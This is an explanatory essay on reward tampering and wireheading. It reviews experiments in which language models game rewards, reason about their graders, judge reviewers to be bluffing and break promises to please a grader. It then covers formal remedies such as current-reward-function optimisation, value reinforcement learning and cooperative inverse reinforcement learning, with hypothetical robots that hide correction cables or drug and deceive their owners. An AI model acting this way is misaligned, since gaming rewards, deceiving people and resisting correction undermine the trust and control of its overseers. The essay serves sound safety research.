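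In one game, a boat is supposed to complete laps of a track and gets reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth over a single arrow. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking inferred the intended route from the layout and completed laps, with a hidden score of about 48 against about 13 for GPT-5-mini. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward, and these also ended up moving back and forth. The larger ones reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, although completing laps would have earned roughly 50 on either measure.

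This is specification gaming, but an agent that wanted as much reward as possible would have completed the laps instead. The models found a way to collect some reward immediately, and training reinforced that behavior before they had tried anything better. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and finer-grained credit for individual steps didn't help.

In another game, the agent is punished for crossing a certain tile, but only when a supervisor is present. The largest trained model reached an observed reward of about 40 but a hidden score of about 25, because it took the shortcut across the tile when the supervisor was absent. This too is an unintended solution, in which the model does what its reward function rewards and does not tamper with the function itself.

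The game closest to wireheading is about watering tomatoes. The agent can pick up a bucket that makes every tomato look watered, and the observed reward counts the tomatoes that look watered. GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4, a gap that Çağatan and Zhao call consistent with exploiting the observation channel. One of the Qwen models scored 5.0 on both measures. But they ran this game only with untrained models and did not tell them the goal, so a model could have picked up the bucket without knowing how that would affect its reward.

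High scores can be misleading. In another game, which tested whether agents accept being switched off, a Qwen model did very well, but it had mistaken the tile that switched it off for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile and concluded that it must have picked the item up.

### Models that reason about their grader

Developers train current language models largely on tasks that another program, called a grader, scores automatically. The grader plays the same role as the robot's owner. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) studied how often OpenAI's o3 model reasoned about graders and scoring during a stage of training that was meant to increase its abilities and came before any safety training.

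Reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the story a model has been given is called metagaming. It became more common as training went on, even on tasks where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Models also began to search their surroundings for a grader. In one scenario, a model answered a survey in private, then had to supply a copy for a safety board. It wrote that it had to decide what to tell the board "to maximize final reward".

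This shows that ordinary training can lead models to think a good deal about reward. But successful reward hacking remained very rare throughout the training tasks, and OpenAI's researchers say that metagaming is not harmful in itself. They also couldn't tell why a model behaved badly just by reading its reasoning. A forum post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, is sceptical of their reading of the transcripts.

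Later safety training had uneven effects. In a scenario about falsifying safety logs, metagaming fell from 55% of attempts to 3%, and misbehaviour fell from 95% to under 1%. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62% to 58%. The researchers don't yet know whether the model in the first scenario stopped thinking about its grader or only stopped writing about it.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a small follow-up experiment in which the model is told what kind of number to give, but also receives a hint that the grader rewards the opposite. The version of o3 from late in the ability training followed the hint more often than an earlier version or the released model. It sometimes did so even when the hint was written in an obscure, hard-to-read programming language. When the experimenters warned it that people would review its reasoning,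 the model sometimes reasoned its way to the conclusion that they were bluffing.

Readers disagreed about what this showed. One argued that only a model that cares about its reward in the current task would cheat so openly, because a model with a secret long-term plan would avoid attracting attention. The reply was that nobody had yet trained this model to look well-behaved, so it had no reason to think that cheating openly would have bad consequences for it. A model that wants reward for its own sake can therefore act the same way here as one that wants reward to protect another goal, and the experimenters say they can't tell which kind this model is.

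### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Turner has written that nobody knows how to test reliably whether a model chooses an action because that action maximises reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, came closest to such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether the models' behaviour changed too.

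To plant a belief, they trained a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, that all treated the belief as established fact. They did not put the belief in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test. Results from a single belief were hard to interpret, because a model that learns that the grader likes a certain programming style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore always planted two opposing beliefs, for example that the grader prefers single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They gave a second copy of the model the reverse beliefs and compared the two copies.

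They first tried the method on models that they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users still favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then applied it to four versions of o3 from the same capability training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions favoured the grader more strongly than the earlier ones. The versions differed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

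In the most striking test, a supervisor asked the model to promise not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy of the model believed that the grader rewards finishing the task and that the leadership wants honesty. The other copy believed that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Change in the odds |
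|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the ability training | 40% | 24% | about 2 times |
| Late in the ability training | 87% | 9% | about 68 times |

In one example, the late version recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. After reasoning that the grader runs tests and would fail an unfinished task, it made the promise and broke it.

This goes beyond specification gaming as people usually observe it, because the late version's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, even when its developers wanted something else. A model that had only learned a habit of finishing tasks would have no reason to stop when it came to believe that the grader rewards honesty. The evidence is limited because the invented documents may have favoured the grader in some way the researchers overlooked, and because training had a weaker effect on some sets of tasks than on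 others. These versions of o3 had also had no safety training.

The test also doesn't show whether the model aims only at the grader's verdict or also at the reward that gets recorded. Højmark and colleagues set the grader's verdict against the wishes of users and developers. For the household robot, the equivalent finding would be that it cares more about the owner's decision to press the button than about the kitchen. That wouldn't show whether the robot would press the button itself. Testing for the equivalent in a model would require a case where the grader's verdict differs from the recorded reward.

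Training a model to hack its rewards seems to make it more responsive to the grader's preferences. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the planted beliefs shifted one choice of programming style towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points. In a version that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards, the shift was 86 points. The same kind of training raised the shift in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 only from 2 to 15 points.

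Similar evidence comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents easily hacked tasks differently from hard-to-hack ones, and that the difference grows during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The model didn't have to mention the grader for this representation to affect its behaviour.

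### Turner's predictions

Turner has set out what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a result in which a system trained by reinforcement learning meets three conditions:

1. When it must choose between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70% of the time, across many kinds of task.
2. This comes from standard training, and not from instructions or examples that tell it to maximise reward.
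3. It tries to influence the signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

None of these experiments meets all three conditions. The late version of o3 came from a standard training run and broke its promise 87% of the time, but it did so to complete the task and left the signal alone. The model in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* did change its reward function, but only in about 0.02% of trials. Africa and Ting's models controlled their own reward, but they never had to choose between a high grade and a good answer because they could have given both.

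Turner's second prediction would fail only if the first one failed and there were also good evidence that the model hadn't simply copied the AIs it had read about. Researchers could provide that evidence by reproducing the result with a model that had never read anything about AI.

Both predictions still stand on this evidence, but they would be hard to refute. A system that tampered with its reward on 1% of days would easily pass Turner's test, yet it would have about a 97% chance of tampering at least once in a year. Developers also try to keep the machinery that computes reward out of a model's reach, so most models rarely get the choice that the test requires. A capable agent waiting for a better opportunity would pass the test too.

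## Judging plans with a fixed evaluation of the predicted world

The household robot reaches for the broom handle because its planner adds up the 1s it expects to receive. In one family of remedies, the robot still predicts what will follow if it washes up or presses the button, but it scores each predicted world with the evaluation it holds now, regardless of how many 1s it would receive.

### The delusion box

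In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave several idealised agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent choose its own observations. Everything the environment sends to the agent passes through the box. At each step the agent supplies an ordinary action and a small program for the box to run. The program initially passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that turns every image into a picture of a clean kitchen, or every reward into a 1.

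| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The total reward it receives | Yes, to turn every reward into a 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Its chance of soon observing that it has reached a goal | Yes, to produce the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, to produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
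| Knowledge-seeking | What its observations teach it about its environment | Not consistently, because it learns little from a sequence it wrote itself |

The reward-seeker doesn't need to be sure that the box exists. Suppose it earns 0.6 per step without the box and assigns probability p to the box existing. If it tries to use the box, it expects at least p per step. If it doesn't, it expects at most 0.6p + (1 − p), which assumes perfect reward in a world without a box. Trying the box is therefore better once p is above 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 71%. The goal-seeker will try the box at a lower probability, because each step of delay halves the value of success. If faking success takes ten fewer steps than achieving it, a probability of about one in a thousand is enough.

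The reward-seeker has to fake only its reward, so it can still observe the rest of the world. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker also have to replace their other observations, which leaves them unable to observe the world as it is. Ring and Orseau argue that when the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, the reward-seeker comes to behave like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. This fits Cohen's description of an agent that fortifies its source of reward.

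Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. However, a household robot built this way would leave its camera alone but wash the dishes only if it expected to learn something by doing so.

### Valuing the kitchen instead of the picture

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, wanted a remedy that would work for agents with ordinary jobs, and he began with an example from his own life. His dogs were out of sight while he was writing. He was confident that they were in the kitchen, and since he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting. He cared whether they were happy and used his mental model of the house to judge whether they were. Watching a film on television would change what he saw without changing what he believed about the dogs.

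His agent computes its utility, the quantity it maximises, in two steps. It first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, and then applies a utility function to the states of the world in that model. In symbols,

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

In this formula, h is the agent's history of actions and observations, q is the most probable model given that history, and z is one possible course of events in the hidden parts of the world. The sum runs over every possible z. For example, the household robot is in the hall and thinks the kitchen is clean with probability 0.9. If a clean kitchen is worth 1 and a dirty one 0, the robot's utility is 0.9. Taping a photograph of a clean kitchen over its camera wouldn't raise its utility, because the robot's model includes the photograph.

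The photograph would do harm in the long run, because the robot could no longer notice a mess. Hibbard calculates this kind of loss in one of his two worked examples. A variable in the environment acts like a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its previous action matches the switch's current position. It normally sees the switch, but it can overwrite what it sees. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so its average utility is 0.875, compared with 0.5 if it overwrites its view.

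Hibbard's agent can learn that there is a switch behind the picture only by tampering with the picture. When it overwrites the picture for a step or two and then stops, the switch's old position reappears, so something other than the picture must have stored it. Cohen's agent ran much the same experiment with a card and concluded that its reward was about the camera. Hibbard's agent only learns more about how the picture works, because its utility function already specifies a target, which the result can't change.

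Hibbard gives examples but no general proof. He also points out that in a world without chance events, an agent with an accurate model wouldn't need to keep observing, so it would lose nothing by blinding itself. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he admits that the method needs an accurate model, but adds that agents without one will have simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

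### Today's evaluation and tomorrow's signal

An agent might still change the evaluation itself. Everitt and colleagues think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem, in 2007, when he was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to have the agent judge every future with its current reward function.

In the notation of the rocks and diamonds example, Sₜ is the state of the world at step t and Θₜ stands for the settings of the reward function in force at that step. At step k, a standard agent and an agent of Schmidhuber's kind choose actions to maximise the expected values of these sums:

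- standard agent: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)
- agent that uses its current reward function: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Both sums run over the future steps, from k + 1 to m, and they differ in a single subscript.

Suppose the household robot has a program that gives a kitchen 1 if it is clean and 0 if it isn't. As before, the robot expects 60 presses in the next 100 steps if it washes up, one for each step at which the kitchen is clean, and 100 signals if it rewires the button and lets the dishes pile up. A robot that adds up signals therefore rewires the button. A robot that scores the predicted kitchens with its present program also expects rewiring to bring 100 signals, but it doesn't count them. It gives washing up 60 and rewiring 0, so it washes up.

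This robot also has no reason to rewrite the program so that every kitchen gets a 1. It would judge that plan with its current program, which gives a filthy kitchen a 0 no matter what the rewritten program would give it. The standard robot seeks a high score from whatever program is installed, while this one uses its current program to evaluate the kitchen itself. The difference resembles the one between mentioning a word and using it. The sentence "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the word, while "Paris has a river" uses it to talk about the city.

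Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a similar design because he thought that reinforcement learning could only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Turner's argument about trained networks gives some reason to doubt that claim, but the design doesn't depend on it. The agent does need to be able to run its reward function on hypothetical situations. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, call this query access, and they tested the idea in another small grid with rocks and diamonds. The agent was supposed to collect diamonds, but there were more rocks than diamonds, and the agent could push a word on the grid to change which of them brought reward.

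A standard agent soon learned to push the word and collect rocks. An agent that used its current reward function left the word alone. It earned less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds. The experimenters had trained one estimate for rocks and another for diamonds, and this agent maximised whichever one matched the current rule. If it pushed the word by accident, it too would switch to collecting rocks.

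### What a causal diagram can rule out

Everitt and colleagues check such designs with causal influence diagrams. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for a quantity the agent maximises, and a circle for any other variable. A solid arrow means one variable may directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a square means the agent knows the variable at the arrow's start when it makes that decision. The agent can have a reason to influence a variable as a means to reward only if that variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a diamond.

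The diagram of a standard robot contains these two paths, among others:

- action now → kitchen later → reward later
- action now → reward function later → reward later

The owner wants the robot to earn its reward through what it does in the kitchen, but the robot can also earn reward by changing its reward function. Schmidhuber's solution, which Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation, removes this second route by calculating every reward with the function that was in force before the robot acted. The robot might have earned more under a more generous function, but its actions cannot change the earlier one.

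A missing path shows that the agent lacks an incentive, but a path can be present without one, for example if the reward function already gives every state the maximum. The result also depends on the arrows that people leave out of the diagram. If the owner reads the robot's program and lends her car only to robots whose program penalises scratches, the program affects the world through her, and the robot may have a reason to change it to influence her decision. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that an agent's reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions.

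Changing the reward program can also affect the predicted world through the robot's own later decisions. Suppose the owner plans to install a new program after 40 steps that rewards silence, and the robot will then stop washing up. If the kitchen is clean 60% of the time while the robot works, today's program scores the next 100 steps at 24 with the update and 60 without it. A robot that takes this into account would gain 36 by hiding the update cable. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that ignores this effect and plans as if it would still be using today's program at step 100. It predicts 60 either way, so it won't use even one step to hide the cable.

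In the original grid, where the program wrongly starts out rewarding rocks, the agent that protects its function avoids the user who would correct it and keeps gathering rocks. The agent that ignores future changes accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. An owner who expects to make mistakes would want the agent that accepts correction, even though it won't guard its program against accidents or intruders.

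### A photograph over the lens

A program can't observe the kitchen directly, only a record of it. If that record is a stream of camera images, today's program will give a 1 to a predicted image of a clean kitchen even if the kitchen is dirty. In the diagram, this creates a path from the robot's action to the way its camera works, then to the image, and then to the reward. Keeping the program fixed doesn't remove this path, because the robot can use it without changing the program.

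| Plan for the next 100 steps | Predicted 1s in the memory cell | Today's program applied to the predicted images | Today's program applied to the predicted kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash up | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Rewire the button | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Tape a photograph of a clean kitchen over the camera | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues model this in a grid where the agent sees only four nearby squares and can stick pictures of diamonds to its lens. It gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. If the agent and its reward function use the same camera, tampering also hides information the agent may need for planning. With separate cameras, tampering doesn't hide this information, so the agent has a stronger incentive to tamper.

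One fix is to give the reward function the full record of the agent's actions as well as its observations. The function could then reward the agent only for going one step up, one step to the right and stopping, which puts the diamond in the right place. But anyone who could write such a function could just as easily program the agent to follow that route.

The other fix, Hibbard's, is in the last column of the table. It gives the reward function the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. The reward function then has to decode those beliefs correctly, and further training can change how the agent encodes them. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. The agent's model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) before retraining and (0.1, 0.9) after, so a reward function designed for the old encoding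 would favour the opposite behaviour.

A model that has learned only to predict observations may also leave things out. If nothing the robot will ever observe could reveal the dirt under the fridge, the model can predict just as well without representing it, in which case the evaluation can't score it.

### Finding the kitchen in a learned model

The last column also holds only if the program can find the kitchen in the robot's world model. The equivalent step is easy for a chess program, since the designers write the model themselves and can say which positions are wins. A household robot has to learn its model, so its designers must write the evaluation before they know what the model will look like.

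Hibbard suggests that designers supply descriptions, in words, pictures or sounds, and that an algorithm match them to parts of the agent's learned model. For example, a utility function might give a 1 when John Smith is healthy, so the agent would have to find both John Smith and his health in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists and doesn't say how it would work. This is close to Cohen's doubt about turning a sentence into a program that does what the sentence means. AI systems now recognise people and dishes in images very well, but the evaluation has to pick out the dishes themselves, even when the image shows something else.

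Arbital's *Environmental goals* illustrates the same difficulty with the example of a person who presses a button whenever she sees an apricot on a plate. It proposes a test, which nobody had run when the page appeared. In early training, designers limit the agent's actions so that it can earn reward only with real apricots. They then lift the limits, which gives the agent easier ways to get reward. The agent passes if it uses its new freedom to supply apricots more effectively.

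Designers could try to train the agent not to tamper by marking some of its fake successes as fake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, comments on the page that this may teach the agent only to keep its own hands off the button. If a stranger interfered with the button, Yudkowsky would place more hope in an agent that had identified the apricot as the cause of the signal.

Demski, in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, considers how an agent might learn such a target from examples. Suppose people want an AI to build bridges, and train a classifier to recognise successful bridge-building in camera images. The AI could satisfy the classifier by playing a video of a bridge in front of the camera. People could add such videos to the training examples as failures, but they couldn't foresee every trick. Demski instead suggests having the AI learn a model of the world purely by prediction, and then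 training the classifier on the states of that model. The AI may then reject even an unfamiliar trick because nobody has built a bridge.

But the classifier could also learn that a bridge is whatever people labelled as a bridge in the training examples. Suppose people label 1,000 examples and make ten mistakes. The intended rule agrees with 990 labels, and the rule about labelling agrees with all 1,000. If people make no mistakes, both rules agree with every label. More examples of failure don't help, because people would have to label the same example as both a bridge and not a bridge to refute the wrong rule.

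This is the same ambiguity as with the box and the camera, except that the classifier now has to learn what its labels refer to, instead of the agent having to learn what its reward refers to. Demski suggests asking people to judge imaginary bridges in worlds where nobody labels anything, which would separate the two rules. The AI would then have to explain its models in terms people can understand. The forum post *The Pointers Problem* argues that people's values concern things in their own models of the world, and describes pointing an AI at such things as the main conceptual barrier to aligning it.

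### When the concepts change

A fixed evaluation may stop fitting the agent's model when the model changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them. The agent then can't tell which of the futures it predicts would meet its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model includes.

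He proposes translating each state of the new model into a state of the old one, or into several with different probabilities, and valuing the new state by the values of those old states. If U is the old utility function and φ is the translation, the value of a new state s is the expected value of U(φ(s)). The best translation is the one under which each model most closely simulates the other, both in how actions change the state and in what the agent observes.

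In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best translation from ten runs of a simple search program matched the old ends to the new ends and divided the new middle position about equally between two old positions, so the agent would still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

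De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. It is also unclear what a good translation would be. Suppose the household robot starts with a model in which kitchens are either clean or dirty, and later learns about bacteria. A counter covered in salmonella can look clean, so the translation would probably count it as clean. The owner, who wasn't asked about bacteria when she specified the goal, might disagree.

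The translation could bring back the delusion box. A dirty kitchen with a photograph of a clean one over the camera lens would produce the same images as a clean kitchen. If the old model did not represent cameras, the method would tend to count the photograph as a clean kitchen, because it favours translations under which both models predict the same images. Demski would instead keep the original labelled examples and train a new classifier on them whenever the model changes. This avoids translation but relies on ambiguous labels.

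The robot's model also has to include the robot. *Embedded Agency* calls agents like AIXI dualistic, because they stand outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Such an agent can learn that steam on a lens blurs its images. But it can't represent steam getting into its computer and changing how it thinks, even though that computer also stores the evaluation that is supposed to stay fixed. To represent this, an agent would need hypotheses that connect its observations, beliefs and goals to particular pieces of hardware. Nobody has a general method for building such hypotheses into an agent that keeps learning and may replace its own parts.

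### The easy problem and the hard one

In Demski's terms, the easy problem of wireheading is the incentive to hack whatever system supplies the reward. An agent solves it by judging plans with its current evaluation instead of predicting what the evaluation will output later. In the hard problem, the evaluation depends on a person whom the agent can manipulate.

The household robot's owner may not be able to write down what she wants from a kitchen, so suppose the robot's fixed evaluation gives a 1 for every step at which she is satisfied. Drugging her coffee still scores higher than washing up, because the drug satisfies her more reliably. The robot can choose to drug her while using its current evaluation throughout, without changing any program or covering any camera.

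The owner could ask to judge each plan before the robot carries it out. She would reject the drug if she understood the plan, but the robot could get her approval by calling the pills vitamins. Demski mentions another design, in which the agent picks each action for the approval that action alone would get, without planning to raise approval over time. The robot would then have no reason to mislead her today to win approval tomorrow. But it would need a model of her judgement that she could trust, and it would have to compete with robots that plan ahead.

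## Treating reward as evidence about a hidden goal

The owner's satisfaction makes a poor goal because the robot can produce it with a drug, but it could still be a clue. On this approach, the robot doesn't know how she wants her kitchen, and a button press is evidence about that. A robot that forges a press should learn nothing from it, just as a job applicant learns nothing about his own abilities from a reference he wrote himself. De Font-Reaulx similarly describes people's rewards as evidence about what is valuable. To build a robot that treats presses this way, designers have to give it an account of when a press is good evidence.

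### What a drugged press is worth

Suppose the robot has washed the dishes but not mopped the floor. It thinks there is a 50% chance that its owner wanted only the dishes done, in which case it has succeeded, and a 50% chance that she wanted the floor mopped too. When she is sober, she presses the button with probability 0.9 if the kitchen is as she wants it and 0.1 if it isn't. A press is therefore nine times as likely after success as after failure, and it raises the robot's belief in success from 50% to 90%.

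The robot could also drug her coffee so that she presses the button whatever she thinks of the kitchen. Its conclusion from that press would depend on its evidence model, which gives the probability of each signal under each hypothesis about the goal.

| What the robot assumes about a drugged owner | Chance of a press after success | Chance of a press after failure | Belief in success after a press |
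|---|---|---|---|
| She presses whatever happened | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The drug works four times in five and otherwise does nothing | 0.98 | 0.82 | 54% |
| She presses just as she would when sober | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |

If the robot knows that the drug always works, the likelihood ratio is 1 and it gains nothing by drugging her. It also loses the information from her honest response, which would have moved its belief to 90% or 10%. At 10%, it would know to fetch the mop. The robot therefore has a reason to keep her sober and the button working.

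The danger in the last row arises when the robot's world model includes the effect of the drug but its evidence model doesn't. The robot is then certain that the press will come, and predicts that the press will leave it 90% sure of success. A robot that consistently believed the drug made no difference would expect a press only half the time. It would also expect its belief to fall to 10% if no press came, so on average it would expect its belief to stay at 50% and would see no point in the drug.

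What the robot infers from reward therefore depends on its evidence model. Designers could write the model by hand, but they would have to anticipate misleading rewards caused by things like drugs, threats, flattery, cats and damp wires. The robot could instead learn it from experience, but as long as nobody has drugged the owner, all three rows fit its record equally well. Even after some presses from a drugged owner, the robot could learn that they were uninformative only if it had another way to find out whether it had succeeded.

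### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, turn the idea into a formal design. The owner has a true utility function u\*, which gives a value to each state s of the world. The robot never observes this value. It receives the observed reward

r = d_s(u\*(s))

where d_s is a delusion function that describes what the reward channel does to the value in state s. Normally d_s leaves the value unchanged. If the robot has taped down the button, d_s turns every value into 1.

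The robot has two sets of beliefs. B covers what will happen: B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of receiving reward r there. C covers the goal: C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. When the robot receives r in state s, it discards every utility function that gives s a different value and rescales the rest. It chooses the action with the highest value of

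V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s)

where the sum runs over all states, rewards and utility functions.

This agent still forges its reward. It updates as if the signal were undistorted, so a reward of 1 convinces it that the present state is worth 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that V(a) then equals the expected observed reward, which is what an ordinary agent maximises.

One example is a chess program that assigns probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1 and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The program's best plan is to lose on purpose and rig its sensor to read 1. That reading rules out the hypothesis that losing is bad, so the program has in effect chosen the evidence that points to the easier goal.

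The remedy is a constraint on actions. The agent may take an action only if, in every state that might result, its two sets of beliefs agree about reward:

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every r

Here C(r | s) is the probability, according to the agent's beliefs about the goal, that s is truly worth r. The chess program is certain that its fixed sensor will read 1 but assigns only a 1/3 probability to losing being worth 1, so the constraint rules the plan out. The constraint would also rule out the drug, because the robot is certain that the button will be pressed but assigns only a 50% probability to the kitchen being right.

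The agent can still learn under this constraint. Everitt and Hutter compare it to someone looking in a fridge, where deciding to look shouldn't make them more confident that there is milk, but seeing milk should. The value of an action reduces to Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s), which is how good the agent expects the resulting state to be, given its present beliefs about the goal. The reward no longer appears in the formula.

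If the agent were programmed with that last formula directly and updated C after each reward, its goal would change slightly at each step. It would then have the same reason to block its own learning as the robot that hides the update cable.

In a small simulation with 20 states and ten possible utility functions, an ordinary agent always chose a state where the reward was falsely set to its maximum. The constrained agent based its beliefs about the goal on two states whose rewards the experimenters knew to be undistorted. Under most settings, the constraint then allowed it to choose only undistorted states.

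The main attraction of this design is that nobody has to list the ways of tampering. Designers do have to supply beliefs about the goal that match the agent's predictions wherever the signal is undistorted, and a mistake there can defeat the constraint. For example, a robot already certain that its owner would love to be drugged could drug the owner, because both sets of beliefs would predict a reward of 1. The proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how well an approximate match between B and C would work. Designers wouldn't need the constraint if they could specify exactly how every state distorts the signal, because they could then have the agent maximise the undistorted value, but Everitt and Hutter fear that this is too hard in most settings.

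### Learning from what people do

A button press tells the agent little about the owner's goal, since it carries a single bit. The owner's other behavior, such as scrubbing pans, throwing out old milk and sighing at the floor, is also evidence. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches someone act and infers which reward function would make those actions sensible. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in this approach. First, the agent should not simply adopt the inferred reward function as its own. A robot that watches its owner make her morning coffee should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible while the robot watches is not teaching it very well.

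"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game between a human and a robot in which a hidden parameter θ determines the reward at each step. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows θ, and the robot starts with a prior over it. At each step they see the state of the world, choose their actions and see what the other did. The best pair of strategies depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's current probabilities for θ, so the robot can use the human's actions as evidence about θ without keeping a record of the actions themselves.

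An example with office supplies shows why the human would teach the robot her preferences. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she were alone, she would make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.04. But the robot might conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, which are worth 46.8 to her, when 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to make one of each. This lowers the reward from her own items by 0.04, but if the robot infers that she has little preference and makes 50 of each, she gains 3.2 from its items.

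The robot has to know that she is teaching, though. If it assumed that she was acting as if alone, it would mistake actions meant as a lesson for actions she prefers. The robot's evidence model here is its account of how people choose their actions, and the original game assumes that they choose perfectly. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) relax that assumption in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and also make the game much faster to solve.

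### Actions also arrive through a channel

In the game, the robot sees the human's actions directly, but a real robot sees them through a camera. Cohen's objection on Hear This Idea, that an agent can tamper with any physical evidence about its goal, therefore applies here too. The household robot could show its camera a film of its owner looking happy in a filthy kitchen. Cohen and colleagues also have concerns about inverse reinforcement learning as a proposed remedy.

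The best reply is that the robot would have no reason to show itself a film of its owner. The film doesn't change what she wants, and a robot that knows it is watching a film won't take it as evidence of what she wants. The robot might still wonder whether the goal was the picture, as Cohen's agent does when it holds up a card, but the owner's behaviour can count against that hypothesis. She spends an hour scrubbing pans, when she could have taped a photograph of a clean kitchen over the lens if she had wanted only a picture. A bare reward signal gives the robot no comparable evidence, because a 1 in the memory cell looks the same whatever the owner had in mind.

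This seems to me to answer the charge that such a robot must want to seize its camera.

A robot that treats reward as evidence about a hidden goal may still misread that evidence. If it mistakes a film for a live view, or has a faulty camera in one room, it can unintentionally reach the wrong conclusion about its goal.

Researchers had argued about this informally, according to Everitt and colleagues' paper on corrupted reward channels, which describes a case where the robot goes wrong. There are two rooms, and in the second the robot always sees the human take the same action, whatever she really does. This could mean that she likes the second room, or that she prefers the first and the robot's view is faulty. The room is laid out so that both hypotheses predict exactly the same observations. If the robot considers faults unlikely, it concludes that she likes the second room and stays there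 forever, which is the worst it could do. The case is somewhat contrived, and Everitt and colleagues think that such robots may be less vulnerable than ordinary reward-maximisers.

### When honest evidence can win

The impossibility result of Everitt and colleagues, with its mirror-image hypotheses, allowed every kind of corruption. They also show that an agent that treats reward as evidence can do badly even when corruption is rare. In their example, the agent can go anywhere and stay there, most places are fairly good, and at most two places give a false reward. With 100 places where corruption is possible, the agent can still lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step in the worst case.

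The agent fails because it can learn about each place only by being there. After visiting every place, it settles on the one whose observed reward seems the best sign of true reward. But it would observe the same things if that place were one of the two corrupt ones, and nothing it sees elsewhere could reveal the corruption.

An agent can better infer the true rewards if it can learn about one place while in another. Suppose the hall and the kitchen are each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts what the robot learns there. If the robot observes 0 for the hall while in the hall and 1 for the kitchen while in the kitchen, it can rule out only that the hall is worth 1 and the kitchen 0. If it instead gets a report on both rooms in each room, and both reports give 0 for the hall and 1 for the kitchen, the reports must be true, because any other answer would require both rooms to be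 corrupt.

In general, the agent can learn the true reward if it can observe each place's reward in at least one of these ways:

- from a place that it knows to be safe
- from more than 2q places, where q is the largest number of places that could be corrupt

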